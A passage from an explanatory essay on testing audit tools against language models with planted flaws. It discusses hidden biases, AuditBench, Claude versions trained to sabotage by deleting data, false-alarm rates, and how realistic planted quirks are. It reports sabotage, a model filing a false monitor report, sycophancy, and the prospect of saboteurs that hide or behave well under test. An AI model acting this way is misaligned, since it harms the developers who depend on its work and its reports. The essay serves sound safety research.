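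The auditor recovered the race bias best, then the gender bias, then the age bias, even though it questioned the models with the age bias most. The last column of the table suggests that this is because the models differed in how often they voiced their bias. When a model writes that an Asian patient may need a lower dose, the auditor only has to check that hypothesis, but when the reasoning never mentions age, the auditor has to think of varying the patient's age itself. Across all 163 models, the rank correlation between how often a model voiced its bias and how well the auditor did without white-box tools was 0.79.

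The three biases differ in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't prove that voicing the bias caused the auditor's success. But a difference in the biases' strength is not an obvious alternative explanation, because the race and age biases had to meet the same thresholds.

The white-box tools helped least with the biases that were hardest to find. All three improved results on the race bias, which was already the easiest to find, but honesty steering made results on the age bias worse. With one model, steering produced a reply that mentioned lithium, a drug that did not appear in the case. The auditor then suspected a link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested the patient's age. The auditor's score fell from 3.1 to 1.0 on a scale from 1 to 5.

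Wang and colleagues trained the models only on answers and did not script the reasoning, which makes the result more relevant to real models. As models become able to solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, their proxies may resemble the age bias more than the race bias.

### Clean models and false alarms

A trial of a detector has to include clean models as well as flawed ones, because a detector that flags every model would catch every planted flaw. A test of an X-ray classifier has to include healthy patients for the same reason. All the models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, and the investigator's instructions are to identify it, whereas a developer examining a new model does not know whether it has a flaw.

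Allowing ten guesses also makes the task easier. An attempt counts as a success even if nine of the guesses are wrong, but a developer would have to investigate all ten. Some guesses scored as wrong may describe real faults, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove faults that the original model already had.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent tested all five, and a human auditor then had two hours to read the results and decide which models were saboteurs. The auditor classified all five correctly, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss.

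The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models, though the benign models also raised suspicion. One of them, for example, wrote a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Two benign models are too few to measure the rate of false alarms. A method that wrongly flagged 78% of benign models would still clear both of them about 5% of the time (0.22²).

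Working alone, the automated agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always identified the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into average scores and an overall report. The auditor caught the other two by reading the conversations with the worst scores, a small group of cases that the averages had again hidden.

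An invented example shows why the rate of false alarms matters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, and a detector finds 58% of these, the best rate in AuditBench. If it also flags 10% of the clean models, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 29 | 21 |
| Clean models | 95 | 855 |

Only 29 of the 124 flagged models, or 23%, would have a flaw. If the detector wrongly flagged half of the clean models, the figure would be about 6%, barely above the 5% the developer started with. In the first case, a model that isn't flagged has a 2.4% chance of having a flaw (21 out of 876), down from 5%. That reduction is useful, but too small to justify trusting a model with dangerous work.

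### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

Planted flaws may be cruder than those that arise naturally in training, or leave clearer traces inside the model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that all versions showed it about equally often.

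The researchers then tried to recover the quirks with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The method succeeded 41.1% of the time on average. It succeeded only 10.8% of the time when the researchers instead blended the quirk into the model's normal training on people's preferences between replies. They also used distillation, training clean models on the replies of models that already had a quirk. The method succeeded on these models 16.3% of the time on average.

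This is good evidence for the objection, because the behaviour was about equally strong in each case and only its origin differed. A proxy goal that arises in ordinary training probably resembles the blended quirks more than those added afterwards. The tools also generally did best when they could compare the model with a version from before the quirk, and developers often have no clean version of a real model. But the models had only about a billion weights each and the quirks were harmless, so the size of the effect in a large model with a dangerous goal is unknown.

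Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports a more obvious giveaway. The researchers collected 18,584 text completions from document-trained AuditBench models, and 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI system or its maker. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection with the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour. By these figures, roughly 3% of all completions described the hidden behaviour without any connection to the prompt (0.152 × 0.41 × 0.5).

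An AuditBench developer replied that the main results came from the Llama models, while Arcadia had tested the Qwen versions. Another commenter thought much of Arcadia's wider evidence of damage was weak, but agreed that the planted behaviours were easier to notice than they should be for testing audits. The leak is a reason to give more weight to the demonstration-trained models, but it doesn't invalidate AuditBench.

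The training that plants a flaw can also make it harder to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the models with harmless quirks, using a tool that reads likely words from a model's activations. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Some models in another collection, trained only to answer yes or no, could no longer explain their decisions, so the auditor lost a source of evidence. Real flaws can also be obvious. Users noticed the sycophancy of the updated GPT-4o within days of its release.

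A detector's success rate on planted flaws cannot be used to estimate how many real proxy goals it would find. AuditBench tested each tool hundreds of times, but on only 14 behaviours, and the next model's flaw may resemble none of them. Failures are more informative. If a tool misses a confirmed flaw in a model that otherwise works normally, a developer should not use that tool to rule out the same kind of flaw in a real model. Success supports only the conclusion that the tool can find this kind of flaw when someone has planted it in this way.

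The saboteur trial has the same limit. It suggests that Anthropic's audit would catch a current model that openly sabotaged the company's work. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide, to make their sabotage look like honest mistakes, or to behave well when they recognised a test, and they list all three as harder cases that future trials should cover.

### Making planted flaws more realistic

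Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on many versions of the same flaw, planted by different methods and matched for strength. They suggest including distilled models because these take few resources to make and are hard to interpret. A tool that works on all the versions is less likely to be detecting only a trace left by one training method.

Wang and colleagues try to limit the damage that planting does to the rest of the model. They found that training on pairs of better and worse answers preserved more medical knowledge than training on the biased answers alone. They then moved the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

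new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × biased weights

At q = 1 the model keeps the full effect of the training, and at q = 0 the bias is gone. In one model with the age bias, reducing q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, and the bias fell below the required level only when q was 0.6 or less. Medical accuracy recovered as q fell, so a small reduction in q could undo some of the damage to accuracy while keeping the bias.

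Another common remedy is to mix ordinary conversations into the training data, but Szablewski and colleagues found that this sometimes made a quirk harder to detect and sometimes easier. In the clinical models, the mixing changed the style of the reasoning, for example by adding bullet points, which made the altered models easier to tell from the original.

Arcadia Alignment proposes going further by imitating the training that developers use and looking for flaws that emerge from it. But the more naturally a flaw arises, the less certain researchers can be of what it is, which is a drawback because a blind trial needs a known answer.

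One compromise is to plant a correlation in the training data instead of planting the behaviour itself. Palepu and Beam did this with symbols on chest X-rays, and Mishra and colleagues did it with mathematics problems whose answer was always option A. In a blind trial, the language models that kept choosing A on shuffled problems could serve as the flawed models, and those that had learned the mathematics could serve as the clean ones. Both groups would have been trained on the same data.
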